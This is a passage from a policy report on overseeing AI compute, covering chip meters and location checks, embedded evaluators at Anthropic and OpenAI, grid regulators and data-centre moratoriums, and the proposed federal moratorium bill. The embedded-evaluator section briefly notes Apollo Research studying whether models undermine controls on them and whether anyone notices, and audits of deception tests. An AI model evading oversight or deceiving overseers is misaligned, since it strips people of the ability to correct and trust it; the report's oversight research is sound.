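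Each provider also sees only its own customers. If a developer rents from several providers, none of them knows how much computing it uses in total, so someone would have to combine their records. Checking people who use finished models would be harder still, because it would involve huge numbers of small, often automated requests and raise greater privacy concerns.

### Checks built into chips

If chips could keep trustworthy records of their work, an overseer would not have to rely on the developer or the cloud provider. Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 measures, both administrative and hardware, that proposals for AI regulation and treaties often take for granted. Some measures have several ratings because their simple versions are more developed than their secure ones.

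| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ready now | Cloud usage records, power monitoring, inspections, export controls, reporting duties |
| Needs engineering but no new science | Customer identity checks, registers of chips, software that verifies a chip's location |
| Needs research and development | Meters on chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that can start only with several parties' cryptographic approval |

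The measures in the first row rely on records, electricity meters, customs data and visits to buildings, and none is part of a chip. Inspection is the only ready measure in Ansari's verification category, which covers ways to check a company's claims. It takes a lot of labour and shows only what is happening during the visit.

Location checks are the hardware measure closest to being ready for use. A trusted server sends a coded challenge to a chip and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years. These checks would help enforce export controls, but they wouldn't show what a chip is being used for.

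To find out what a chip is used for, an overseer would need a meter that counts its operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and network traffic, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and the chip's owner may be able to interfere with them. A more secure design places a second processor between the chip and the outside world, inside a case that detects tampering. This processor would keep a tally that the owner couldn't alter, but nobody has yet published how much it would slow the chip.

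Other proposals would let a developer prove claims about a training run without handing over the model. In one, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data used. An inspector later repeats short stretches of the run and checks that each copy leads to the next. Another uses a sealed area of the chip to certify facts such as the total compute used. The versions Ansari reviewed worked on one chip at a time, whereas frontier training runs use many thousands.

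Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure meters, and that wide deployment would take four more years. If they started at the end of 2026, meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Deployment could be faster. If the world's AI compute keeps growing about 2.25-fold a year and every new chip has a meter, metered chips would provide more than half of all compute within a year of their introduction and 80% within two. Even then, the first metered chips would not arrive until mid-2028 or later because of the development time. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach a working month before that.

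How much security a meter needs depends on who might cheat. Ansari distinguishes companies that want to avoid costs from states that can take chips apart in specialised laboratories. For companies, a meter only has to make evasion cost more than compliance, and existing security features may nearly do that. A treaty between rival states needs stronger guarantees, and Ansari's central finding is that the measures most useful for a treaty are the least developed. As with nuclear inspections, it may be enough that tampering leaves evidence for an inspector to find, so Ansari does not think these measures have to be impossible to defeat.

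### Evaluators inside the companies

A developer's own staff are best placed to know what its chips are doing. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees a position close to that of staff, with company equipment, desks in its offices and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR is allowed to publish its findings and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

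*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures among the categories that Anthropic may redact. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR's earlier study of the pace of research at Anthropic shows how such rights work in practice. Anthropic could decline individual requests, though Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR's report includes a table of the evidence METR saw but could not describe, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so readers can tell what kind of evidence is missing.

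Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give outside evaluators employee-level access too. The programme that followed in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026), the company named four assessors:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors, and whether anyone would notice.
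- **Goodfire** analyses the internal workings of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and expects to test the company's monitoring systems again.
- **Transluce** has six weeks from early December to judge the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.

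*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce, 2026) says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI must approve the staff involved and can request redactions of any non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about.

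Apollo Research has similar rights to explain how restrictions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise.

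### Can any of them see how compute is allocated?

METR has come closest to finding out. Part of its study at Anthropic was meant to check how the company divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR did see data on training compute, which is only part of R&D compute.

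Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators monitor measures such as its published figures on compute allocation. If they do, they will be the first outsiders in this report able to check such figures from inside a company. It is less certain how much the public would learn, because Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish in full. The tasks described for OpenAI's four assessors cover the behaviour of models and the systems that monitor them, but not how the company divides its chips between research and serving.

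The raw data should not be hard to find, since a company that shares thousands of chips among competing teams has to track which jobs get them. It is harder to decide what each job is for. A run that teaches a model to find flaws in software could count as safety research, capabilities research or product preparation. An evaluator checking a limit such as Larsen and Dean's 15% cap on capabilities research would have to read code and question staff, and would need fixed definitions to prevent the company from relabelling its work. The evaluator could then compare the jobs' total computing with the chip owner's billing records to check that no large block was missing.

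Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside the largest banks. Those examiners are public officials whose access is granted by law. METR and the assessors at OpenAI have access by agreement with the companies, and METR has acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its own future access. No public body automatically receives their findings. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

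Under the Transluce agreement, Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, while the public gets an edited version. A law could require evaluators to send the unredacted findings to a regulator as well, so that the regulator could see how a company uses its compute without competitors seeing it.

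## Can grid regulators, states and towns slow construction?

The officials who can delay a data centre today mostly deal with electricity, land or pollution. They can refuse a site, make its developer wait or attach conditions. But each controls only part of the process, and the federal government wants to speed up the slowest part, connecting to the grid.

### How a large site gets power and permits

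A developer can build a data centre only where the town or county allows it. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide that favours tighter limits, describes how local governments can ban data centres, restrict their size or pause approvals while they rewrite their zoning rules.

The developer also asks the local electricity utility for a connection. The utility and the company that owns the high-voltage lines study whether the grid can carry the extra load and what new equipment it would need. Utilities generally have a legal duty to serve customers in their territory, so they are more likely to delay a data centre or charge it for upgrades than to refuse it. The regional grid operator may hear about the project only through the utility. PJM, the largest operator, has no queue for large customers and relies on what utilities submit, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks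 Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026).

| Step | Who decides | What they can do | What they judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use and building permits | Town, city or county | Refuse, pause, attach conditions | Zoning, noise, water, local services |
| Grid connection | Utility, line owner and grid operator | Delay, charge for upgrades, offer a limited service | Whether the grid can carry the load |
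| Supply contracts and rates | State utility commission | Approve, change or refuse | Reliability and other customers' bills |
| Air and water permits | State or local environmental agency | Refuse, delay, set limits | Pollution and water use |
| Operation | Grid operator and utility | Cut the power in an emergency | Reliability |

Developers can seek these approvals at the same time, so a three-month delay to a water permit does not postpone a data centre's opening if the grid connection is still a year away. Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, says that a very large data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build and that grid approval has been taking years. The grid connection therefore often determines when a site that depends on it can open.

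### FERC's orders of June 2026

FERC, the federal energy regulator, oversees electricity transmission between states. It supervises six regional grid operators, each with a tariff that sets the rates and rules for using its network. The operator of the main Texas grid is not one of the six.

In October 2025 the US Energy Department asked FERC to take charge of connecting large electricity users to the grid. The department proposed rules for facilities of 20 MW or more, joint studies of new users and new power plants, and a requirement that users pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. State regulators opposed this expansion of federal authority, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*.

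FERC took a narrower route. On 18 June 2026 it told each of the six operators in an order that their tariffs appeared to be unjust and unreasonable because they lacked clear rules for large users. The operators had 60 days to defend their tariffs or explain how they would change them. The order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), defines a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site. It cites a forecast that PJM's peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with 30 GW of that coming from data centres.

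The orders are meant to connect these customers sooner, and the Department of Energy (2026) welcomed them as a way to deliver "speed-to-power". FERC wants operators to finish their studies in 60 to 90 days, while some now take about nine months. A site waiting only for its study could open roughly six months earlier.

Other parts of the orders protect existing customers. A data centre's electricity supplier would have to provide financial security, so that other customers don't pay for a substation if the data centre never opens. It would also have to disclose similar requests it had made elsewhere. These conditions discourage speculative projects but help serious ones, which would face less competition for the engineers' time.

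The orders could also make the build-out easier to see, because grid operators would have to publish searchable data on individual large loads, and the grid upgrades they require, before connecting them. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* notes FERC's concern that line owners do not have to install the equipment a grid operator would need to disconnect a large user remotely.

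FERC did not claim the wider authority that the Energy Department had offered it. States still regulate retail sales and choose which power plants to build. FERC also told PJM to avoid disrupting existing deals and to allow time for deals close to completion, so the new terms would mostly affect later sites.

### What the operators have filed

The 60-day period would have ended in mid-August. According to the National Law Review, operators could ask FERC to pause the proceedings until 16 November. In August, FERC moved the deadline to that date for five operators and to 20 November for the sixth. All six proposed new rules instead of defending the old ones. The table uses Gayed's summary of the filings.

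| Operator | Filed in November | Some of the proposed terms |
|---|---|---|
| ISO-NE (New England) | 13th | Cuts to non-firm users when power reaches $250 per MWh |
| PJM (mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest) | 16th | One-year joint study; flexible users must cut demand within five minutes |
| MISO (much of the Midwest and South) | 16th | $250,000 non-refundable application fee; cuts at $100 per MWh |
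| NYISO (New York) | 16th | Cuts at $200 per MWh |
| CAISO (most of California) | 16th | No set price for cuts |
| SPP (the central plains) | 18th–19th | Limit on what other customers pay for upgrades; cuts at $25 per MWh |

Under non-firm service, a data centre connects sooner but accepts that the operator can cut its power when the grid is short of power. SPP already had a version of this, which FERC approved in June, according to *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service* (Howland, 2026).

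The fees are too small to deter a frontier developer. By Epoch AI's estimate, a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, so MISO's application fee is less than a thousandth of one per cent of the cost of such a site. Losing power is more expensive. Spread over five years of continuous use, the capital cost alone is

$38 billion / (1,000 MW × 43,800 hours) ≈ $870 per MWh

That is far above every price in the table. At $25 or even $250 per MWh, an owner would rather run its own generators than let the chips stand idle. Under PJM's proposal, a user on one of the flexible services would lose the service for 120 days if it ignored one instruction to cut demand, and a second failure would end the service. For a one-gigawatt site with no other supply, 120 idle days would waste about $2.5 billion of capital. Grid operators could therefore impose heavier penalties than most regulators, though only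 for endangering the grid.

PJM's central proposal is to study new users and new power plants together in a single year, about half as long as its present process takes. But in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, written for a trade association of corporate electricity buyers, Miller (2026) argues that the combined queue would delay connections for both users and power plants.

On 9 October FERC rejected most of a stricter PJM plan to cut power to large users that did not bring matching new generation. FERC did so because the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). The November version attaches cuts to services that customers choose in return for a faster connection, so data centres can avoid the condition by waiting.

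If FERC considers the new proposals inadequate, it may write the rules itself. Commissioner David LaCerte called this "a statement of duty" in June (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). But FERC would be objecting that connections were too slow, too unclear or unfair to other customers. The orders do not address whether the country is building too many AI data centres.

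### Texas can cut the power

Texas goes further than PJM did by making emergency power cuts compulsory for large users. The state's main grid operator, ERCOT, handles about 90% of its electricity demand. Under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, data centres and other large non-critical users must accept cuts when ERCOT has to disconnect customers to keep the grid stable, according to Utility Dive. The text published by the Texas Legislature also lets ERCOT order large users with backup generators to switch to them or reduce demand once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market.

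The first test of the law's rules for data centres beside power plants came in July 2026. The developer Crusoe wanted to connect a 260 MW AI data centre, planned with Google, at a wind farm of about the same capacity in Armstrong County. The new data centre appears to be part of Goodnight, the site due to overtake Colossus 2 in 2027. Another Crusoe data centre at the wind farm was already required to shut down within 30 minutes in an emergency, and ERCOT wanted the same condition for the new one.

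Crusoe and its partners objected that ERCOT was counting the wind farm twice, since the two data centres could together draw about 525 MW but the wind farm could supply only 265.5 MW. The Public Utility Commission of Texas sided with ERCOT because, if only one data centre shut down, the other would use the wind power that the grid needed. The commission also rejected an argument that sudden shutdowns could damage servers and cause data loss, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. It considered this a commercial risk that the companies had accepted in return for a faster connection.

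The new data centre will not be paid for shutting down. Utility Dive reported that ERCOT should give an hour's notice when practicable, and that a physical breaker can disconnect the site if the operator doesn't comply. But the order covers only the part of the site that shares the wind farm's connection. Another 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines are under construction there, and ERCOT's instructions would not apply to them.

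Texas has shown that a public body can require an AI data centre to be ready to switch off within half an hour. The requirement has little effect on the pace of AI development, because even 100 hours of cuts would be only about 1% of a year, and backup generators could cover some of them. The commission could not use the same power to stop a dangerous training run, because the rule applies only to grid emergencies.

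Texas can also refuse some projects before they connect. When a proposed data centre would share an existing power plant's connection, the rules in the Texas Register (2026) give ERCOT 120 days to study the plan. The utility commission then has 60 days to approve it, attach conditions or deny it.

Governor Greg Abbott caused a larger delay. In a letter on 3 August, he ordered an audit of every data centre waiting for a connection, after some had failed to answer an earlier survey on water and power use. ERCOT postponed the next phase of its new group study, due to start four days later, until the audit was complete. It had received applications from large users for more than 233 GW, over 11 times the total power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database. Many of those projects will never be built, but the postponement also delayed the serious ones.

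### On-site gas and the Memphis case

A developer can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating its own electricity. Developers plan to power two of the six large Stargate sites, in Shackelford County and New Mexico, with on-site gas engines or fuel cells. These two sites account for 47% of the planned IT power across the six. Grid operators can't block them by refusing a connection, so the agency that issues air permits makes the important decision.

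Building a power plant also involves delays. Gayed reports that GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines and grid equipment, has a $196.7 billion order backlog. Developers may still prefer that wait, particularly if grid rules become stricter. White & Case suggests that Texas's 30-minute shutdown rule could encourage fully off-grid sites. If so, a rule meant to protect the grid would also put some data centres outside the grid operator's control.

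xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis shows how hard it is for local regulators to keep up. The company finished the site in 122 days, a third of the time that PJM's proposed study would take. Of the 35 gas turbines there in spring 2025, xAI had applied for a permit for only 15, and the county health department did not grant it until July. Residents, who already faced an unusually high risk of cancer, feared that the turbines would make the air worse. A community organisation began to monitor the pollution itself, and the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI, according to Brookings.

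Public pressure led xAI to remove turbines. But the Memphis utility was already supplying some power and had received a request for more, so the turbines seem to have been partly a temporary source until more grid power was available. The site's computing capacity has roughly tripled since September 2024. The dispute affected the site's power sources and pollution much more than the amount of computing it did.

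An air regulator could have had more influence before the turbines were running. In Texas, VoltaGrid needed a pollution permit before it could install most of the engines for the Shackelford campus, and the state's two-month pause on approvals delayed such projects. But the regulator decides only whether a plant meets pollution standards, so a developer can satisfy it by using cleaner engines and keep the same number of chips.

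### State and local pauses

A moratorium stops new permits for a set time, however good the application. According to Brookings, at least 15 US states had considered one and at least 100 local governments had approved one by late July 2026. The table combines Brookings' examples with some from the AI Now Institute.

| Place | What the pause covers | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State | State environmental permits for data centres using 50 MW or more | Up to one year | Imposed by executive order in 2026 |
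| Maine | Permits for data centres | Until November 2027 | Passed by the legislature, vetoed by the governor |
| AEP Ohio's grid | New data-centre connections | Until July 2025 | Ended |
| Prince George's County, Maryland | New data-centre development | Six months | Approved in September 2025 |
| Coweta County, Georgia | Data centres | 180 days | Approved |
| Groton, Connecticut | Data centres above 5,000 square feet | One year | Followed by a ban above 12,500 square feet |

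New York was the first state to impose a pause by executive order. During the pause, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation must identify possible new rules for data centres. Developers can still build data centres below 50 MW. One just under that limit could hold roughly 28,000 to 48,000 H100-equivalents if it used the chips in today's leading sites. At 40% of peak speed, even 28,000 of them could train a model past the EU's compute threshold in less than two weeks. New York set the limit for environmental reasons, and it may be sensible for that purpose, but it would still allow sites that can train large models.

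Maine's governor vetoed the bill because it did not exempt one project with strong local support. The same conflict could arise elsewhere, since a data centre can bring tax revenue and construction work to one town while affecting electricity bills across a whole region. Groton, by contrast, used its temporary pause to prepare a permanent ban.

Most of these pauses are short compared with the one to two years it takes to build a large data centre. They also do not affect existing projects. Brookings expects that moratoriums will not slow data centres already under way nationwide, and it wants communities to use the time to gather information and negotiate better terms.

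Where a pause applies matters more than how many places adopt one. None of Stargate's seven sites is in New York, so that state's order does not affect them. Texas has three of the six large sites and 46% of the planned IT power across those six. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised to pause all data-centre permits in Texas. That would not stop Abilene, which is already running, but it could delay later permits for Shackelford and Milam and any expansion in the state. It would also cover on-site power plants, which a pause by ERCOT does not.

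### How much has opposition stopped?

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March. That roughly matched the total for all of 2025. In the second quarter the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

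The published totals combine blocked and delayed projects, which affect the supply of compute very differently. A $5 billion campus that permanently lost its permit adds as much to the total as one that waited three months for another hearing. The totals for the two quarters may also overlap, because a project can face delays in both.

The dollar values are hard to convert into computing capacity because some developers include chips in a project's price and others include only the buildings. Epoch AI's cost estimates give a range.

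| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Projects blocked or delayed | 75 | 45 |
| Stated value | $130 billion | $68 billion |
| IT power if the value includes chips | 3.4 GW | 1.8 GW |
| IT power if it covers only buildings, land and utility works | 10.8 GW | 5.7 GW |

Opposition affected between 5 and 17 GW of projects over the half-year. Even the lower figure is large compared with the 15.7 GW of working IT power at the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database. But many of the opposed projects would have failed anyway. Uptime Institute expects developers to build only half of the proposed sites above 100 MW. If that applies here, opposition stopped or delayed about 2.5 to 8 GW that companies would otherwise have built, though we don't know how much of this was only delayed.

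Contested projects made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in the second quarter. The share among all new US data centres may be lower, because Data Center Watch studies opposition and is more likely to notice a project once people object to it. Its count of 843 opposition groups in 49 states is better evidence of how widespread resistance has become. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026.

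### Where blocked projects go

The AI Now Institute warns that local bans can push data centres into neighbouring places with weaker rules. It cites an xAI project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line to Mississippi, where it would affect the same people's air and water. The institute does not count such moves, so its example doesn't show how often they happen.

Large projects probably relocate often, because developers already apply in several places at once. This is why FERC wants applicants to disclose similar requests elsewhere. A company already preparing a second site might lose only a few months, while one that has to start again could lose the full one or two years. OpenAI moved the planned expansion of Abilene to other sites for commercial reasons, which suggests that a large developer can move even a gigawatt of planned capacity without abandoning its programme.

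The United States has tens of thousands of counties, cities and townships, so 100 local pauses leave developers many alternatives. The best sites are rarer, since a gigawatt campus needs cheap land, a gas pipeline or strong power lines, and often water. As more local governments with such sites refuse projects, developers will have to accept slower or more expensive ones. Pauses across several large states would have a much greater effect than the same number of local bans.

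Delaying data-centre construction slows AI development only if buildings are the scarce input. At the end of 2025, companies had chips equivalent to millions of H100s waiting to be switched on. If those chips are waiting because sites are late, each blocked data centre keeps more of them in storage. If chip production is the tighter limit, the same chips will go to another site and total compute will hardly change.

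### Power, water and land, but not AI risk

None of these bodies has a mandate to judge whether advanced AI is arriving too quickly. FERC has to keep transmission rates just and reasonable, Texas's utility commission protects the grid, environmental agencies enforce pollution limits, and towns regulate land use. So they cannot treat a data centre that trains frontier models differently from one of the same size that stores photographs.

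A permit refusal based on AI risk would be easy to challenge in court, because the law requires the decision to rest on other grounds. When an agency has lawful grounds to object, the developer can usually resolve the objection by paying for a substation, recycling its cooling water or buying cleaner turbines. These improvements benefit the neighbours, but they are affordable for a company spending tens of billions of dollars on one site, and they don't change the amount of compute.

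These bodies could still help an agency that did have such a mandate. They know which sites are about to receive power, and grid operators are acquiring the equipment to disconnect them. Abbott's audit in Texas covers each project's funding, power and water needs, ownership and controlling interests, but not who will use the chips.

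## Can national law limit the build-out?

Grid regulators, states and towns have no mandate to restrain data centres on the grounds of AI risk, but Congress could give a federal agency one. Members have proposed laws that would limit how many chips companies can install in data centres, and others that would govern how developers train, test and release models. Congress has passed neither kind, though three states have laws on frontier developers and the Trump administration has used export controls against individual models.

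### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

The most far-reaching proposal on data-centre construction is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, 2026), which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in March. It would stop all building and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes a set of laws on AI.

A site counts as an AI data centre if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. A site also counts, whatever its use, if it can draw more than 20 MW and either delivers at least 20 kW to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. Adjoining buildings under common control count as one site.

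Each test can cover sites that avoid the other. An owner could stay below 20 kW by putting only one air-cooled server of eight H100s in each rack, but the first test would still cover a large AI site. If an owner hid what the chips were doing, the hardware test could still cover the site, because an inspector can apply it by looking at the racks and the power supply. The disadvantage is that the hardware test also covers large liquid-cooled supercomputers for weather forecasting or physics.

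The bill forbids construction to "commence or proceed", so it would halt work already under way. Stargate's Abilene site could keep running, but work would stop at the programme's other six sites. Those sites, excluding Lordstown, account for about 5.9 of the programme's 6.7 GW of planned IT power. A pause on new permits alone would let most of that capacity open by the end of 2028.

The bill also covers upgrades. Otherwise, operators could keep adding compute by putting newer chips in finished buildings. But the bill does not define "upgrading" either, so owners would probably argue that replacing worn-out chips with faster ones is maintenance.

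Before the halt could end, Congress would have to pass one or more laws ensuring that:

- federal officials review and approve AI products before release, to check that they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers, privacy, civil rights or humanity's future
- workers benefit from AI's economic gains, through policies that prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth
- new data centres do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they create union jobs
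- the communities affected by a new data centre can reject it.

One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

None of the conditions concerns the pace of AI development, so once Congress had met them, companies could build as fast as before. Approval before release would also not cover models that a developer uses only for its own research.

### Reports, inspections and exports

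Under the bill, the Energy Department would publish a quarterly report on each AI data centre, covering energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages, jobs, financing, and agreements on land, utilities and dealings with government. The department could check these reports with subpoenas, written questions and inspections, and could make future permits depend on compliance. These powers go well beyond the Energy Information Administration's proposed survey.

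The bill does not require reports to include the number and type of chips at each site or who uses them, which are the facts an overseer of AI would most want. The department could add these requirements because the bill's list is a minimum. The bill sets no fines for breaking the moratorium or filing false reports.

A separate part of the bill would ban exports of AI hardware to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands of Congress. The ban would cover chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presents the ban as a way to stop a global race to build AI that destroys jobs or the planet.

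Few if any countries both approve AI products before release and require the companies' wealth to be shared, so the ban would at first cover nearly every country, including allies. Chip makers would lose most of their customers for new AI chips at home and abroad at once. They could postpone new factories, which would prolong the chip shortage after the moratorium ended.

### Who supports the moratorium?

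Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June. It had nine cosponsors, all Democrats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). A week later the House Energy and Commerce Committee was preparing to vote on data-centre energy legislation, but *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that a moratorium was not under consideration.

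The November elections gave the idea more support. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of* (2026) reported that several House Democrats and two members-elect stood outside the Capitol on 17 November and called for the bill's passage. They included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which most major bills reach the floor. Democrats will control the committee from January.

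Some Republicans also want a pause. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri urged his party to act on a moratorium before it loses its Senate majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas supports local moratoriums. But Matt Hasan, an economist whom Newsweek interviewed, distinguishes politicians who want data centres held accountable from the much smaller group prepared to halt construction nationally.

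Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, remains firmly opposed to a moratorium on AI data centres, Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Daily on Energy* on 18 November. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, argues that a moratorium would limit internet capacity and slow critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

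Both versions lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Even with Democratic majorities in both houses, the bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate. It would then need either the signature of President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centres, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. A national moratorium before 2029 is therefore unlikely unless the president changes position.

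Congress has made more progress on who pays for data centres. The House passed a bill by a large majority that would make state regulators consider charging data centres for the electricity they use, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). The GRID Act, from Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, would require data centres to have their own power source and disclose their current and future utility use. The disclosures would help overseers, but on-site power would put more data centres outside grid operators' control.

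### Would it give Congress time to act?

Sanders's office argues that a halt would slow AI enough for democracy to catch up. Congress does need time to legislate. Even the bipartisan Great American AI Act, which its sponsors released as a draft in early June, had not become law six months later. If Congress debates for a year, AI time horizons will grow about tenfold at their present pace.

However, the moratorium would slow AI least in its early months, when Congress would be writing the laws. The leading developers could still take over other companies' chips and move their own from serving customers to research. The moratorium would have more effect if Congress took several years to write the laws.

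The bill would also give Congress a reason to act. Companies can now keep building while Congress does nothing. A moratorium would stop them until Congress acted, so developers that now resist regulation would have to help negotiate it. Ending the moratorium would normally take 60 Senate votes, which would let 41 senators hold out for stronger safeguards.

A pause gives much less leverage if an executive can end it alone. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals of data centres in September and lifted the pause in November, after losing the election. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated him, had called the pause "a scam" and predicted that he would lift it, according to Hawking's *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (2026).

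But a federal moratorium would put pressure on Congress too, because members would hear from construction workers, chip makers and towns with half-built sites. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of its conditions. Repeal may be more likely because some conditions, such as a law guaranteeing that AI will displace no workers, are almost impossible to meet in full. The companies could accept a shorter list, such as federal safety testing and reports on compute.

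### Investment, property and party politics

Krueger objects that a law meant to stop AI development has to target chips. That objection applies only partly to this bill, because its bans on upgrades and exports restrict where new chips can go. But the millions of chips already running would stay in use, and the bill doesn't limit how much of their time goes to research.

Lost investment is a more immediate cost. At Epoch AI's rates, the 5.9 GW of Stargate capacity that the bill would halt costs about $225 billion, including chips. The loss would be smaller than that, because companies have already spent some of this money and could spend much of the rest after the moratorium. It would still include idle buildings, interest on loans and chips losing value in storage.

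The libertarian Cato Institute calls a moratorium a "policy sledgehammer" that would not fix the grid problems behind public anger. It wants reforms that expand the energy supply, and warns that a halt would weaken American competitiveness. Hasan also considers a national halt too blunt, and would have developers pay the extra costs of power generation and transmission. These alternatives address complaints about electricity bills but not the legislation's other purpose of slowing AI itself, and a larger energy supply would make it easier to build more data centres.

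Cato cites an estimate that building data centres could create 4.7 million construction and skilled-trade jobs. The US construction industry employs only about 8 million people, so the estimate is probably a total over several years or includes jobs outside the data centres. A halt would certainly mean fewer jobs, but this figure is not a reliable measure of how many.

Cato also objects that the federal government would overrule communities on how individual plots of land are used. That is true during the moratorium, but the bill would give communities a right of refusal afterwards. Cato accepts that AI policy is largely a federal matter because AI crosses state lines. A town can judge the noise and tax revenue from a data centre, but a model trained there will affect people everywhere.

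Owners would probably sue over a halt to work already under way. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month pause on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle owners to compensation. The Moratorium Act is harder to defend on that precedent, because it has no end date and would stop projects on which companies have already spent billions.

The bill could also make AI safety a partisan cause. Its sponsors are among the best-known politicians on the American left, and its conditions include union labour, climate protection and sharing wealth. A Republican who fears losing control of AI would have to accept all of these to vote for it. If voters came to see AI safety as part of that programme, narrower safety laws could lose Republican votes.

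Hawley's call for a moratorium shows that the idea can appeal to Republicans, and Cato counts Representative Nancy Mace of South Carolina among those who want some federal limit on construction. The parties seem to disagree more about the conditions attached to a moratorium than about the moratorium itself. But politicians who agree on a moratorium may want it for different reasons. One who mainly cares about electricity bills could stop supporting it once data centres paid for their own power, even if AI development had not slowed.

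Sanders has also proposed a law aimed directly at models. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, according to Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026).

### State laws on frontier developers

The laws on models now in force or due to start are less ambitious. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce severe risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to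 Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

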